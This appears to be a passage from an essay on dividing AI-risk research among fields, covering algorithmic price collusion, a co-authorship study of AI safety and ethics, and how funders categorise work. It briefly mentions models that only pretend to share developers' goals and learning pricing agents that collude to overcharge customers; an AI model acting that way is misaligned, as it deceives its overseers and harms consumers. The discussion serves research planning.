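This scoring rule is called the Borda count, and scholars of voting have long known that adding a weak candidate can change its winner. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that a standard way of training models on human comparisons can amount to a Borda count. A developer who knew voting theory could have expected the problem before training a model. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, should guide this kind of training. Bengio and colleagues now cite that paper.

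Economists can make the opposite mistake and choose questions that suit their methods but matter little for AI risk. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* therefore urges them to ask which risk their research would reduce, and how.

Researchers can also divide the work by how far automation has gone in a domain. As long as people or simple scripts set petrol prices, collusion is a matter for economists and competition lawyers. Once programs learn by themselves to keep prices high, economists need AI researchers' help to find out what the programs have learned and how to change it.

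This division follows how problems change, and it is compatible with Kovarik's view that a problem may come to involve AI researchers later. It works better for tasks than for whole domains. For example, driverless taxis changed the problem of crashes much more than the problem of congestion.

Researchers who wait for a task to reach the right stage can finish too late. Suppose software sets 5 per cent of the prices in a market, its share doubles every year, and a research project takes three years. Researchers who start now will have results when the share is 40 per cent. To finish in time, they have to start on tasks that people still do. But AI may eventually take over almost any task, so an agenda that includes such tasks can become too broad to help researchers decide where to begin.

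*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 technical and institutional questions, grouped by how governments might respond to advanced AI. The team says that many of the questions are still a step or two away from being well-defined projects, and that it can work on only a few of them itself. Grouping the questions by scenario helps readers who already know which future to prepare for, but readers who are unsure still have to choose among hundreds.

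### Handing new questions to an existing field

Kovarik suggested a way to involve other fields without putting all their questions on an AI agenda. People who know both AI and another field would first set out what that field's researchers already know, so that AI researchers do not have to reinvent it. They would then identify the new problems that arise when AI takes over the field's subject matter, and bring them to the field's own researchers. AI researchers would have less to do, and researchers in the other field might turn to questions that matter more in the long term.

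On unemployment, for example, economists already had models of how machines displace workers. AI changes the range of tasks machines can do and how quickly they take them over. The economists' 2025 agenda covers both changes, so they have taken up the new questions, whether or not anyone deliberately assigned them.

Research on price collusion is a more complete success, because economists and lawyers have already produced answers. Their theory of tacit collusion had left open what a learning program would do. By 1999, computer scientists were studying "pricebots", programs that set prices. The subject spread to law and economics journals. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models, cites an article in the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics* on how the law should treat collusion by autonomous agents, and one in the *RAND Journal of Economics* on programs that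 use Q-learning. The newer experiments with language models use markets and measures that economists devised, so AI researchers have also learned from economists. Legislators have made less progress than researchers.

Research on teams of agents is at an earlier stage. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) cites the economist Douglass North on how institutions shape economies, and Elinor Ostrom on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Ostrom's work is a sensible starting point for agents that share a computing budget. But citing a field is only the first part of Kovarik's advice. Completing the hand-over would take new research by people who study human institutions.

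Kovarik thought AI ethics was a prime example of a field that could help, but he advised only experienced and well-placed communicators to approach it. A clumsy first attempt might make ethicists less willing to listen to a better argument later. It might also damage the reputation of people working on AI risk. He was worried too about the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm will go ahead. If ten researchers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a clumsy approach is a good idea, the chance that at least one of them tries it is

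1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent.

### How separate AI safety and AI ethics are

In 2025, AI safety and AI ethics were still largely separate fields. Safety researchers mostly work on controlling advanced systems and preventing disasters, while ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already cause. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together.

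Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model also judged relevant. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, based on all their papers, and then linked co-authors, using only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers.

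Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed. Among the linked authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same group. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a path of five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The 83.1 per cent probably overstates the divide. Authors count as pure safety or pure ethics only if all their papers are purely in that field, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. The figure therefore depends heavily on how the study counts links with mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers. Shuffling the labels does not solve this problem, because it breaks the built-in connection between an author's label and the papers that link the author to others. It would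 be fairer to label authors by their early papers and then see whom they wrote later ones with.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the figure is still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence seems to come from a few people having very many co-authors, regardless of field.

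Co-authorship can also miss other kinds of contact, since an ethicist may read and use a safety paper without meeting the people who wrote it. The study excludes journals and preprints, and the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences were not yet available. The study therefore gives good evidence that few papers combine the two subjects, but weaker evidence on how little the two groups learn from each other. It also cannot show whether Kovarik's advice failed or hardly anyone tried to follow it.

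Two arguments help explain the distance between the two groups. Some ethics researchers think speculation about future catastrophe takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide the design of a model. Knowing each other's results better would not settle either disagreement. That may be why Kovarik's advice was easier to follow with price collusion, since economists could study pricing software without giving up any of their priorities.

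Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They also want shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Their suggestion that each field borrow the other's tools seems more promising, because each would gain something for its own purposes, whereas a co-authorship rule might just add names to papers. Ethics researchers could use methods for examining a model's inner workings to audit it for bias. Safety researchers could use participatory design, in which affected people help shape a system, to decide what values a model should follow.

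The study did not look at economists or lawyers, who may be closer to or further from AI researchers. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter calling on institutions to prepare for AI's effects on the economy and jobs. Computer scientists and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to Newsday. The shared signatures show some agreement about the problem, but signing a letter takes far less effort than doing research together.

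### How funders draw the line

Researchers can ignore an agenda, but they have to fit their proposals to a funder's categories. AI2050, the programme behind the ten hard problems, has the widest categories. Its list could cover both a study of job losses and a new method for training safer models. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million to the programme over five years.

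Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, divided the work by topic. Its 2025 request for proposals offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, such as detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. A narrow call like this makes proposals easier to compare, but this one would not have funded an economist's study of wages.

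In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. It organised much of its funding call by skill, with separate lists of questions for economists and game theorists, complexity theorists, cognitive scientists and others. The project asks economists to help solve the technical problem of alignment, whereas Kovarik hands them the economic problems that AI causes. An economist might study, for example, how to reward an AI system for honest answers when nobody can check them all. The lists also make researchers less likely to rediscover known results, since people who already know the relevant theory can see where it might apply.

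Research on AI's economic effects has its own funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025), which the three people who wrote the economists' agenda organised at Stanford. With separate funding, this work doesn't have to compete with technical safety research for money, but the two groups have fewer reasons to plan projects together.

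Bengio and colleagues want their 2026 priorities to guide research funding, but for some of the problems they describe, more technical research would be a poor use of money. If companies already know how to keep abuse images out of training data but do not do it, a funder might achieve more by paying for common standards or for a study of which penalties would change the companies' behaviour.

Pricing agents that learn to overcharge customers would be harder to fit into existing categories. Deciding who should pay for the overcharge would require an AI researcher to find out how the agents learned to keep prices high, an economist to estimate the loss, and a lawyer to find or propose a basis for liability. Such a project would probably not have fitted Open Philanthropy's call, which was for technical safety research. It would probably not have fitted the Alignment Project either, because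 each agent does what its owner asked.
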